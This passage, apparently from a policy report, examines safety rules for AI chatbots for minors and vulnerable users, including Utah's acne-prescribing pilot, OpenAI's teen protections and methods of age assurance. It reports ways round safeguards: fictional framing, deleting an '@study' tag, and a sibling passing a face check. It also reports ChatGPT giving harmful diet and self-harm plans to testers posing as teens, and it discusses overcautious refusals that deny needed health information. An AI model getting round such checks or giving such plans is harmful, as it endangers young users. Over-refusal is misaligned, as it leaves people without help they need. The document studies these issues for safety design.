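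The acceptable rates of missed emergencies and needless escalations can both depend on the audience. A triage nurse can overrule a needless escalation in seconds, so her tool can produce more of them, at least until she starts to ignore its warnings. A patient at home may have to pay for an unnecessary emergency visit, and she is also less likely to notice when the tool underestimates the urgency. Her version needs a lower rate of missed emergencies, but simply making it more alarming would lead to more unnecessary visits. Asking about diabetes before answering a question about vomiting could reduce both kinds of error.

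### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is testing a different approach, in which doctors check everything at first and gradually check less. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot that lets its AI prescribe acne treatments to adults. Patients pay $4.99 a month, answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with their phones. Under FDA's test, software like this would seem to be a device both because it analyses images for a medical purpose and because it makes recommendations to patients. Utah has relaxed only its own rules on who may practise medicine, and FDA's authority is unchanged.

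The company described three stages in a blog post quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
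| 3 | No stated number | A 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect |

To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The accounts differ on some details. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the second stage would cover roughly the next 500 patients, bringing the total to about 600. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions "hundreds of cases" before a pilot can leave the first stage, and adds that the AI must not have missed any of its hard stops, the rules that force it to block a patient or refer them to a human.

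Those rules exclude anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The AI can prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, not isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. A severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and every prescription then returns to full physician review. The signed *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla's terms of service from disclaiming liability for physical or medical harm that the AI's outputs cause.

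Finding no serious errors in the first 100 or 500 patients rules out only a fairly high error rate. The table gives the probability of finding none at three possible error rates, assuming that physicians would recognise every serious error.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of none in 100 patients | Chance of none in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
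| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

A system that made a serious error with one patient in a hundred would have a better than one in three chance of completing the first stage without one. By the rule of three, a common approximation, seeing no serious errors in 100 patients gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients without one, the bound falls to 0.6%, or one in 167. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without a serious error.

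The pilot's own criterion is weaker still, because it counts serious adverse events, and most errors don't cause one. Suppose the AI made a severe error with 2% of patients and 1% of those errors caused serious harm. Among 500 patients, it would make about ten severe errors, with a 90% chance that none caused serious harm. In the first stage, two physicians can also stop a bad prescription before it reaches a patient, so the absence of harm reflects their work as well as the AI's.

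Physicians' disagreements with the AI are more informative at that stage. But if they agree with it in 95 of 100 cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. The nature of the five disagreements matters more than their number. Two doctors may reasonably prefer different creams, but even one prescription for a pregnant patient would mean the safeguards had failed.

In the third stage, a dangerous prescription that prompts no complaint or escalation has only a 10% chance of being in the monthly sample. The weekly check-ins Nolla plans for its patients may help catch others.

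Even so, the pilot is not reckless. A cream for mild acne seldom injures anyone seriously, so Utah can accept an error rate that would be intolerable for heart medicine. Fadul also said that Nolla had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Such tests can reveal wrong recommendations, but not how real patients describe themselves or use the treatment. Most of the protection comes from the short list of drugs and the exclusions, and 500 cases without a problem would be a poor reason to relax either.

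Fadul hopes eventually to offer the service to patients as young as 13. Evidence from adults would not show how often 13-year-olds misreport their symptoms or misuse a cream. Utah dealt with a similar problem in a pilot by Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Doctronic could originally move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state changed the agreement to require 250 for each group of medications. If the same rule applied to audiences, younger patients would start again at the first stage, with two physicians approving every prescription.

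## Writing different safety rules for different audiences

Nolla's acne service turns away everyone under 18, so the company needs only one set of rules. The operator of a general chatbot could also turn away minors, apply one strict policy to everyone, run separate policies on the same system, or build a separate product for each audience.

### Comparing the options

Suppose minors have 10 million conversations a month with the invented assistant, and its protected policy cuts severe errors from 1 in a million conversations to 1 in 10 million. If the operator runs two policies, it recognises minors in 8 million of those conversations and wrongly puts 5% of adults' conversations on the protected policy. If it builds a separate product for teenagers, half of the minors' conversations move there. If it bans minors but only asks for a birth date, half of their conversations stop and the rest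 continue on the standard policy.

| Option | Minors' conversations, protected policy | Minors' conversations, standard policy | Severe errors with minors per month | Adults' conversations, protected policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strict policy | 10 million | 0 | 1.0 | 90 million |
| Separate policies | 8 million | 2 million | 2.8 | 4.5 million |
| Separate product | 5 million | 5 million | 5.5 | 0 |
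| Exclusion | 0 | 5 million | 5.0 | 0 |

None of the options meets the minors' budget of 0.4 severe errors a month. One strict policy for everyone comes closest, and it doesn't require knowing users' ages. It also protects vulnerable adults, such as the 1% of the assistant's adult users with a long-term illness. But it restricts 90 million conversations with adults, most of whom don't need the protection. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this made it less useful to many people who had no such problems.

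Separate policies spare most adults the stricter rules, but they depend on the operator recognising minors. In the example, 2 of the 2.8 errors occur in conversations where the operator mistook a minor for an adult. Even if the protected policy prevented every error in the conversations it covers, the assistant would still make five times as many errors as the budget allows.

A separate product gives the operator more freedom over the design. For instance, the product could offer fixed choices instead of an open text box. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, by Torney and Radesky, compares this approach to YouTube's decision to split off YouTube Kids. But teenagers may prefer the adult version, which has nothing to protect them.

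Excluding minors spares the operator from deciding what is safe for a thirteen-year-old and halves the errors in the operator's own records, but the total number of errors minors encounter may still rise. If the 5 million conversations that leave the assistant move to a service with three severe errors per million, they produce 15 errors there, and minors encounter 20 a month instead of 10. Exclusion reduces the total only if more than two-thirds of those conversations stop altogether.

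An operator can also choose a different option for each topic. It might ban romantic roleplay for minors, apply the same strict rules on suicide to everyone, and write two sets of rules for dieting.

### OpenAI's Under-18 Principles

OpenAI mostly uses separate policies. Its Model Spec is the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In December 2025 OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced an addition, the Under-18 Principles, for users aged 13 to 17. The principles rest on four commitments:

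- put teenagers' safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals
- encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help
- treat teenagers according to their age, without talking down to them or handling them like adults
- be open about what teenagers can expect

The first and third commitments will sometimes conflict. A sixteen-year-old may feel that a refusal treats her like a child, but if the answer could seriously harm her, the first commitment takes priority. The commitments don't specify how likely the harm has to be. If any risk were enough, the model could hardly discuss cycling, so the threshold depends largely on the rules for particular topics.

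OpenAI wants its models to take extra care when talking to teenagers about suicide and self-harm, sexual or romantic roleplay, explicit or graphic material, drugs and dangerous activities, eating problems and body image, and requests for secrecy about unsafe behaviour. CDO Magazine reported that the limits apply even when a teenager calls the request fictional, hypothetical, historical or educational, which is a common way of getting round a chatbot's rules. The models may not advise teenagers on hiding unsafe behaviour from their parents.

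The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles. Its chief executive, Arthur Evans, urged developers to be more protective of younger users. But the principles treat ages 13 to 17 as one group, without even the small allowance that Adam's Law makes for 16- and 17-year-olds.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute's assessment of the launch, explains that the product is a set of extra prompts, classifiers, settings and interface changes that OpenAI switches on for any account it knows or suspects belongs to a teenager, rather than a new app or a newly trained model.

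The principles already restricted romantic roleplay, and the launch brought stricter rules about relationships. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should also not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. OpenAI also gave parents with linked accounts alerts about eating disorders, and added a reminder to think before uploading a private image.

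Many of the other additions concern homework. For example, parents can set Study Hours, during which ChatGPT tutors the teenager instead of just giving answers. Common Sense Media found that a teenager could avoid the tutoring by deleting the tag "@study" from her message. That may be tolerable for algebra, where the worst result is a copied assignment. OpenAI is stricter about the setting that makes ChatGPT more cautious about gore, unhealthy dieting and romantic roleplay. According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, teenagers can't turn it off themselves, though a linked parent may be able to.

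OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes "more restrictive thresholds" for teenagers than for adults in some areas, including sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, and age-restricted goods and services. A threshold here is the line between allowed and disallowed answers, not the classifier score that triggers an intervention. A stricter line means that some answers acceptable for adults count as failures for teenagers, but it doesn't limit how many failures OpenAI will accept.

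OpenAI trained the rules for teenagers into GPT-6 Astra and added safeguards around the model, so one layer may catch what the other misses. But both layers depend on a sign that the user is under 18, so neither protects a teenager whom OpenAI mistakes for an adult.

### One request under both policies

Suppose the invented assistant's operator adopts rules like OpenAI's, and a user asks for a fasting schedule. The conversation might go as follows.

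| The user's message | Standard policy | Protected policy |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a daily fasting schedule to lose weight | Asks about diabetes, pregnancy and past eating disorders, then gives a moderate schedule | Gives no schedule, explains why fasting is risky for someone still growing, and offers help with regular meals |
| Says that she fainted after training | Stops the plan and tells her to see a doctor promptly | Does the same, and encourages her to tell a parent or coach |
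| Asks how to hide skipped meals from her family | Declines and explains that hiding meals can be a sign of an eating disorder | Does the same, encourages her to talk to someone she trusts, and may alert a linked parent |
| Says that the schedule is for a character in a story | Writes the scene, schedule included | Writes the scene without a schedule that anyone could follow |

The policies differ most in the first reply, when nothing in the message suggests danger and the operator can rely only on the user's age. After she mentions fainting, they are nearly the same. A miss therefore causes the most harm early, before the conversation gives the assistant a reason to be cautious.

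The protected policy has to withhold the schedule, because a warning alone may change very little. *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Ortutay, 2026) describes 2025 research in which researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT typically warned them about risky behaviour and then gave detailed, personalised plans for drug use, calorie-restricted diets or self-injury. A reviewer who checked only for a warning would have approved many of those answers.

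A model can withhold a schedule and still discuss the subject. In CW Pakistan's example, the model should steer a teenager who wants a "comic book" physique away from steroids and extreme bulking. It can still give him ordinary advice about training and food. A healthy sixteen-year-old who plans to fast for Ramadan needs to know how to stay hydrated and when to stop. A rule that blocks every question about fasting would make her less safe, so the operator should limit the rule to weight-loss plans.

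Romantic roleplay is an easier case because refusing it rarely denies anyone information they need. The protected policy can ban it, and the standard policy can allow some of it, though OpenAI's models shouldn't encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships with them.

Even a ban needs careful wording. A rule against romantic language, read literally, would stop the assistant from helping a teenager with a love poem for English class. The Model Spec also has a narrower rule, which Common Sense Media quotes, against suggesting that the model "has personal feelings for a U18 user", and that rule would allow the poem.

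OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, which can lead to gaps, inconsistent enforcement or overly broad filtering. OpenAI therefore released six teen safety policies that outside developers can give directly to a model that classifies content. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. None is specifically about self-harm, so a developer using only this set would need to write that policy separately.

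All six are content policies, used to judge what a message contains. Mathilde Cerioli is chief scientist at everyone.AI, one of the groups that advised OpenAI. She called the policies an important first step towards work on how a model's behaviour affects young people over time. Her organisation has written an initial policy on exclusivity and overreliance. An operator needs a similar policy to deal with the kind of harm alleged in the Raine case, where many of the replies would look reasonable on their own.

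### A looser standard for adults

An operator that protects teenagers separately can also relax its rules for adults. OpenAI openly planned to do this. Nolan's *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (2025) reported that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults. OpenAI delayed the feature twice, then shelved it indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

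The evidence on gore is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports what share of answers to a set of difficult prompts did not break OpenAI's policy on gore. The policy covers graphic or gratuitously gory content but not violent roleplay or help with violence.

| Model | Score on difficult gore prompts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship | 0.708 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model | 0.600 |
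| GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest | 0.585 |

Sol broke the policy in about 29% of its answers, compared with 20% for GPT-5.5. According to the card, the two models performed similarly except on gore. The card adds that OpenAI further restricts gore and sexual content on ChatGPT for users it believes may be under 18.

The lower score means the model broke the existing rule more often. A looser policy would probably have raised the score, because fewer answers would have counted as violations. In the card, OpenAI gives no reason for the drop and does not claim to have deliberately loosened its standard for adults.

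Like OpenAI's other tests on deliberately difficult prompts, this one doesn't measure how much gore ordinary users see. OpenAI also ran it without the safeguards ChatGPT adds around the models, so the scores don't measure what a teenager with the extra protections would see either. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol on gore in tests with those protections on.

Still, OpenAI released the models with the lower scores, so in practice it accepted more violations on such prompts. That is easier to defend for gore than for suicide, because a gory description rarely does an adult lasting harm. But relaxing the standard policy makes each failure to recognise a minor more dangerous. If the severe error rate under the invented assistant's standard policy rose from 1 to 1.5 per million conversations, the 2 million conversations with unrecognised minors would produce 3 errors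 a month instead of 2. The extra error is more than the 0.8 from all 8 million conversations on the protected policy.

A looser adult standard also creates a sudden change at 18. Once OpenAI identifies a teenager's account as an adult's, it automatically turns off the sensitive-content setting and ends any link to a parent. A girl with anorexia is no safer on her eighteenth birthday than the day before. Vulnerable adults can turn the setting back on to get some of the stricter rules, but someone who wants a fasting plan has little reason to do so.

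### How other companies treat minors

Anthropic requires users of its AI products to enter an adult's birth date, according to Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* (2026). Teenagers have little incentive to give their real ages, and one who lies falls under whatever rules Anthropic applies to adults unless the company detects that she is underage.

Google offers one version of its Gemini chatbot for children under 13 and another with protections for teenagers. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* page lists both as "High Risk", so a version made for children is not necessarily safe for them. The page also lists Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, as an "Unacceptable Risk".

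*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta removed passages from its internal content standards that had permitted romantic interactions with children. A chatbot that followed those standards could have harmed a child and still passed a compliance test. Semafor reported in July 2026 that Meta had just announced alerts for parents whose children discuss self-harm with its chatbot. The following month, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including some that involve AI chatbots (TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026)).

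Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, excluded minors from open-ended chat but not from the whole service. Fortune (2025) reported in October that the company would end this chat for under-18s by November 25. Until then it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit over the following weeks. It also announced a new system for checking ages. Australia's eSafety Commissioner lists videos, stories and streams among the features that teenagers can still use. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes the new Stories format, in which users choose how the characters and plot develop.

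This removes the open-ended relationship and keeps some of the creative play. Common Sense Media had said the platform's roleplay and joint storytelling could stimulate imagination, though it recommended against the service for anyone under 18. Child safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages. A fifteen-year-old who passes as an adult can still have conversations the company considers unsuitable for minors.

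### What stricter rules cost teenagers

Stricter rules can prevent a teenager from getting health information she needs. A fifteen-year-old with type 1 diabetes may ask how many carbohydrates are in her lunch, or what to do about her insulin if she skips a meal. A filter that treats these as dieting questions and blocks the answers could leave her in danger, so the refusal might itself be a severe error. OpenAI does allow teenagers some use of health features. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, eligible teenagers in the United States can connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT, and a parent with a linked account can turn this off.

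Answering mental health questions and refusing them both carry large risks. Common Sense Media says emotional support is one of the most common uses of AI among young people. It tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found failures across conditions such as anxiety, depression and eating disorders, which together affect about 20% of young people. Robbie Torney, who runs its AI programmes, concluded that AI is not safe for this kind of support. But a chatbot that refuses to discuss mental health at all also fails a girl who only wants to know how to ask for a counsellor.

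Rules can also make a chatbot condescending or cold. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice president, told Ortutay that the company wanted to avoid "talking down" to teenagers. A chatbot can do this by giving a reason for withholding part of an answer and then helping with the rest. Warmth is harder to get right. Torney and Radesky note that teenagers can make ChatGPT's style friendlier and more enthusiastic, although the rules forbid it to imply that it has feelings. They suspect that a warm voice can affect a teenager emotionally whatever the model is told to say about itself.

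A teenager who dislikes the rules can go elsewhere, and one who wants to talk about self-harm in private has a reason to avoid a service that might alert her parents. Suppose again that the less careful service makes three severe errors per million conversations. Putting all minors on the assistant's protected policy would then reduce total severe errors as long as fewer than about 31% of their conversations moved to that service. Strict rules on the most dangerous topics can therefore be worthwhile even if they drive some teenagers away. Rules that annoy teenagers without preventing severe errors are much harder to justify, because they send conversations to the less careful service without making the assistant safer.

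OpenAI and Common Sense Media disagree about whether teenagers should be using ChatGPT at all yet. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares keeping them from AI until adulthood with keeping an earlier generation off the internet. It reports that in a given week nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. But this figure doesn't show whether they benefit, and a teenager who asks ChatGPT about chemistry may also confide in it. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in keeping teenagers as users.

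Common Sense Media supports separate experiences for minors in principle. But after its tests, it called on OpenAI to stop marketing ChatGPT for Teens and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the company can offer a safe version. The test results are a strong reason to distrust the current protections but a weaker reason to exclude teenagers, because they don't show where those teenagers would go instead. Some of the most likely alternatives also did badly in its tests.

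## Inferring who is using the system

In the worked example, the operator mistook minors for adults in 2 million of the minors' 10 million monthly conversations. How accurately an operator can tell them apart depends on its evidence about who is typing. *Age assurance* means establishing a user's age by any method, from asking for a birth date to inspecting a passport. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods into verification against a known date of birth, estimation from features such as a face, inference from other facts about the user, and parental control. All of these concern age, so an operator needs other evidence to learn that a user is ill or in crisis.

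### Stated age and signals from the device

The easiest evidence to get is the birth date a user enters when she signs up. Teenagers have a reason to lie about their age and adults rarely do, so an operator can usually believe a user who says she is a minor but should give much less weight to a user's claim that she is an adult.

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, as passed in 2025, requires operating system companies to ask for the user's age or birth date when someone sets up an account. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Apps then request a signal that puts the user in one of four age ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The app never needs the birth date, and a parent enters it once instead of once per app.

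But the act doesn't require anyone to check the answer. A teenager who sets up her own phone can enter a false date, and every app on it then gets the wrong age. A father who sets up a tablet in his own name and hands it to his daughter causes the same error without lying. The act does tell developers to rely on their own information if it clearly and convincingly shows a different age. A chatbot's operator often has such information, because its users talk about their lives.

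### ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI tries to catch false birth dates by predicting users' ages from how they use their accounts. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as account age, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time and stated age. A help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user discusses. The prediction can override the birth date, so someone who signed up as an adult may still be placed in ChatGPT for Teens.

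If a new prediction suggests that an adult account belongs to a minor, OpenAI turns on the teenage protections and emails the user. An adult can appeal through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. If the user sends a document, Persona checks that her selfie matches the photo on it. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. A user who doesn't respond keeps her account, with the protections on.

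The best-known figure for the system's accuracy comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the newspaper reported that the system had at times classed minors as adults in about 12% of cases, and that ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18. If that rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors a week would have received the adult version. The 12% rate comes from an unspecified period before the report, and OpenAI may have improved the system since. No newer rate seems to be public.

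A miss rate is also hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, since a system that classed everyone as a minor would have no misses. OpenAI has not published a false alarm rate for adults either. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had been placed in the teenage version and that users worried about giving up privacy to get out of it. This is evidence that false alarms happen, but it doesn't establish how often.

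If the invented assistant missed 12% of minors' conversations instead of 20%, 1.2 million of those conversations would stay on the standard policy. At the error rates from the comparison of policies, minors would encounter about 2.1 severe errors a month instead of 2.8, which is still above their budget of 0.4.

The newest public evidence on failures to detect minors comes from a test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, in which adult accounts never switched to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the testers sent about 1,000 prompts in a week, with hints such as locker combinations and middle-school homework. In one reply, ChatGPT wrote that "at 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing".

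The test covered too few accounts, all of them artificial, to estimate a miss rate. It may also have been harder than real life for a system that looks at patterns of use, since professional testers may not use a chatbot at the hours a child would. But that doesn't explain why repeated statements of age had no effect. The model that wrote the replies had evidence that the account-level system either didn't receive or didn't act on. An operator could fix that without collecting more data.

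### Age from the conversation

The conversation may be an operator's only evidence of who is using its chatbot, especially when the chatbot runs inside another company's app. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, tested how well a system could identify minors from dialogue. They generated 8,328 Chinese dialogues about personal problems and studying, and tested their system on 1,665 in which nobody stated an age or school stage. Half of the speakers were minors. The system found 90% of them, and 94% of the speakers it flagged were minors. The same language model with a simple prompt found 88%, but only 83% of those it flagged were minors.

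These results imply that the full system wrongly flagged about 6% of adults. Minors have only a tenth of the conversations in the invented assistant's traffic, so the same rates would flag about 9 million conversations with minors and 5.6 million with adults. Nearly four in ten flags would be false alarms, compared with 6% of flags in the test.

The false alarm rate among ordinary adults might also be lower in real traffic, because Zhang and colleagues chose adults who were easy to confuse with teenagers, such as university students. But they also built the dialogues to contain clues about the speaker's stage of life, and a teenager who asks for a fasting schedule in one sentence gives almost none. When the evidence is insufficient, their system answers "adult", which the paper says does not verify adulthood. An operator that copied this default would miss every teenager who revealed nothing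 about herself.

People also find the task hard. Fifty adults read 40 of the dialogues, most of which were chosen for difficulty, and were right 72.6% of the time. On borderline cases their accuracy was 54.8%, little better than chance.

Writing style can mislead a system about who is writing. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each one to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old had joked about hockey tickets. DeepSeek V4 assigned the teenager's answer to an adult in 90% of trials, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 8%. When Lee removed the three options and asked for an age, even Claude Fable 5 gave a range that included 17 or a guess within three years of it only 26% of the time, and three of the models never did.

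The three texts show that a model can mistake formality for maturity. They are too few to show how often this happens, especially since Lee picked a set in which style contradicted age. The three least accurate models also reported average confidence of 73% to 88%, so an operator shouldn't base a threshold on a model's stated confidence without checking it against users of known age. A model might also make the opposite mistake and take an adult who writes simply, perhaps in a second language, for a child.

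### Whose age it is

A clue about age may not be about the person typing. "The maths exam is on Friday" could come from a pupil, her teacher or her mother. Zhang and colleagues' system has to use only clues to the current speaker's age, and disregard quotations, memories of school and remarks about someone else's child.

Suppose a mother tells the assistant that her fifteen-year-old daughter has started fasting and asks how long is safe. If the operator mistakes the mother for a minor, the assistant might follow the protected policy and withhold an explanation she needs. If the operator correctly treats her as an adult but ignores the daughter's age, the assistant might give limits meant for an adult's body. The assistant needs to know both who is asking and who will bear the risk. A teenager could also pretend to be the mother, and the operator has no way to check. Whoever is asking, an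 answer about warning signs and when to see a doctor would be suitable, but a fasting schedule would not.

Shared accounts cause a different problem. If parents and children use the same account, any single age category will be wrong for somebody. Checking documents doesn't solve this, because it establishes who was present at the check, not who uses the account later. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account after its owner verifies their age. This spares adults repeated checks, but if a verified father lends his account to his son, no later prediction will move it to the teenage version. The model could still respond to what the son writes, so an operator that relies on account categories should let strong evidence in a conversation override them, at least until that conversation ends.

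### Faces and documents

Software can estimate age from a face, but only roughly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such software on millions of photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, updated August 2025) found that the best algorithm was off by an average of 2.2 years for people aged 18 to 24 in immigration office photographs. That error is too large to distinguish 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds.

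Services deal with this by adding a margin. Under a rule called Challenge-25, the software accepts anyone who looks at least 25 and asks everyone else for other proof of age. The table gives NIST's results for four algorithms under this rule.

| Developer | 17-year-olds accepted, average | Girls of 17 born in East Africa accepted | Boys of 17 born in Eastern Europe accepted | Adults asked for more proof |
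|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 2.4% | 7% | 0% | 12.6% |
| Innovatrics (newer version) | 4.8% | 17% | 0% | 12.1% |
| Yoti (newest version) | 6.7% | 11% | 0.6% | 9.2% |
| Viante | 37.3% | 60% | 2% | 3.6% |

Viante's algorithm inconveniences few adults because it overestimates the age of many people, including minors. Even perfect software would ask 13% of adults for more proof, because NIST gave equal weight to every age from 18 to 71, and 13% of those ages are below 25. Nearly all of the adults asked would be young, and young adults would make up a larger share of many chatbots' users than in NIST's weighting.

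The averages also hide large differences between groups. Among 17-year-olds, Innovatrics' algorithm accepted about one in six girls born in East Africa and no boys born in Eastern Europe. That gap is far larger than the margins of error for single groups, which are up to five percentage points. An operator that knew only the average of 4.8% would underestimate the misses among those girls by a factor of more than three. Regula's algorithm accepted only 0.1% of 14-year-olds, so a seven-year margin stops nearly all younger teenagers and fails mostly for those close to 18.

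Age estimation software is improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that in May 2026 the lowest error rate under Challenge-25 was 1.7%, and that gaps between demographic groups were shrinking among the newest algorithms. But the direction of the remaining errors is unhelpful for protecting minors. For example, *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) found that its model tended to overestimate the ages of younger people and underestimate those of older people.

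Australia's government commissioned a separate trial before its ban on social media for under-16s. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D* (2025) covers 13 suppliers of age estimation, including Persona, and more than 27,000 tests on face images. The best systems had an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 years in controlled settings. Most correctly passed at least 92% of adults when they required an estimated age of 19 or more. *Part D* calls expecting estimation to enforce an exact age without a margin of error a "fundamental misunderstanding". Some systems were less accurate for older adults, for people who weren't white, and for women and girls close to an age limit. The training data also included few Indigenous Australians. The trial's main report, *Part A*, nevertheless concludes that the systems performed "broadly consistently" across demographic groups. Given NIST's results, operators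 have reason to ask for the figures behind such a summary.

None of these averages covers deliberate cheating. NIST didn't test disguises or make-up, and *Facial Age Estimation* (2025) describes attacks that use another person's face with that person's help. A teenager's older brother could take the selfie for her. This matters for ChatGPT because passing Persona's check ends both the teenage protections and any further age prediction. OpenAI's help page doesn't specify how far above 18 a user has to look.

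Identity documents are more precise near the age cutoff, since a passport distinguishes someone who turned 18 yesterday from someone who turns 18 tomorrow. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part C* calls verification a high-assurance method for this reason. Verification can still fail if a user borrows or forges a document, although matching the document to a live selfie makes borrowing harder. It also excludes adults who have no suitable document or won't send one to a service they don't know.

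### Illness and crisis

The operator has to judge a user's mental state almost entirely from what she writes, and reassess it as the conversation goes on, because no document can show that someone has gone from calm to suicidal during a single conversation. A doctor's letter might confirm that she has anorexia, but few people would upload one to a chatbot, and it wouldn't show how she is now.

Sometimes that evidence is better than anyone else's, as it was with Sophie Rottenberg. But other people hide suicidal thoughts even from a chatbot, or mention them once and then ask something that looks harmless. The system could also raise false alarms, because a novelist, a nurse and a man recalling a crisis from ten years ago may all use the same words as someone in immediate danger.

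OpenAI uses safety summaries to combine warning signs from separate conversations, a safeguard it calls *safety context*. Mental health experts advised the company on when to create a summary and how long the model should take it into account.

The published evidence that this works comes from OpenAI's own tests. Besides the gains on suicide and self-harm, OpenAI reported that safe responses in conversations about harming others improved by 16% within one long conversation and by 52% across several. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a false note could make the model treat a healthy user as suicidal in a later conversation. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries, so the summaries seem to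 do little harm in everyday use.

OpenAI has also tested GPT-6 Astra, with and without safety context, on conversations in which no single message reveals the danger, and reported significant gains for the new model on all of these tests. But like OpenAI's other tests on difficult conversations, these can't show what share of real crises the system detects. In May 2026 the work also covered only self-harm and harm to others, so it would not have covered a teenager whose questions about fasting revealed an eating disorder over several weeks.

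Fowler's account of ChatGPT's alerts to parents is outside evidence about a related system. On new accounts, testers posing as teenagers talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour, and their "parents" received no alert. The testers received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. A system that needs such a long history would not alert the parents of a girl who first mentions suicide on the night she is in danger. The missing alerts don't prove that ChatGPT failed to detect the risk, though, because OpenAI may require stronger evidence to contact a parent than to change an answer.

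### The privacy cost

An operator that wants fewer misses without more false alarms needs better evidence, which usually means watching users more closely or collecting proof of identity. Both affect adults, who have nine-tenths of the hypothetical assistant's conversations. If the assistant wrongly flags 5% of adults as children, those adults have to choose between showing their faces or documents and accepting rules meant for children.

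Lueks and colleagues also warn that age checks could lead to surveillance, the exclusion of people who can't pass, and "function creep", in which a system built for one purpose acquires others. A government that can make websites check for age could later use the same system to restrict political material. German law requires online services to allow anonymous or pseudonymous use where this is feasible and reasonable, so age checks that force people to open accounts may conflict with it.

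The Age Assurance Technology Trial found signs that some suppliers kept data they didn't need because they expected regulators to ask for it later, so promises to delete images are worth auditing. Inferring age from conversation avoids collecting images, but the operator then has to analyse what people say about their families, schools and health. Zhang and colleagues advise against basing high-stakes automatic decisions on such an inference alone, and call for human review and a way to appeal.

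Several designs reduce the cost of checking age:

- Software on the user's phone can estimate her age from a selfie and send the service only a yes or no. Two suppliers in the Australian trial worked this way.
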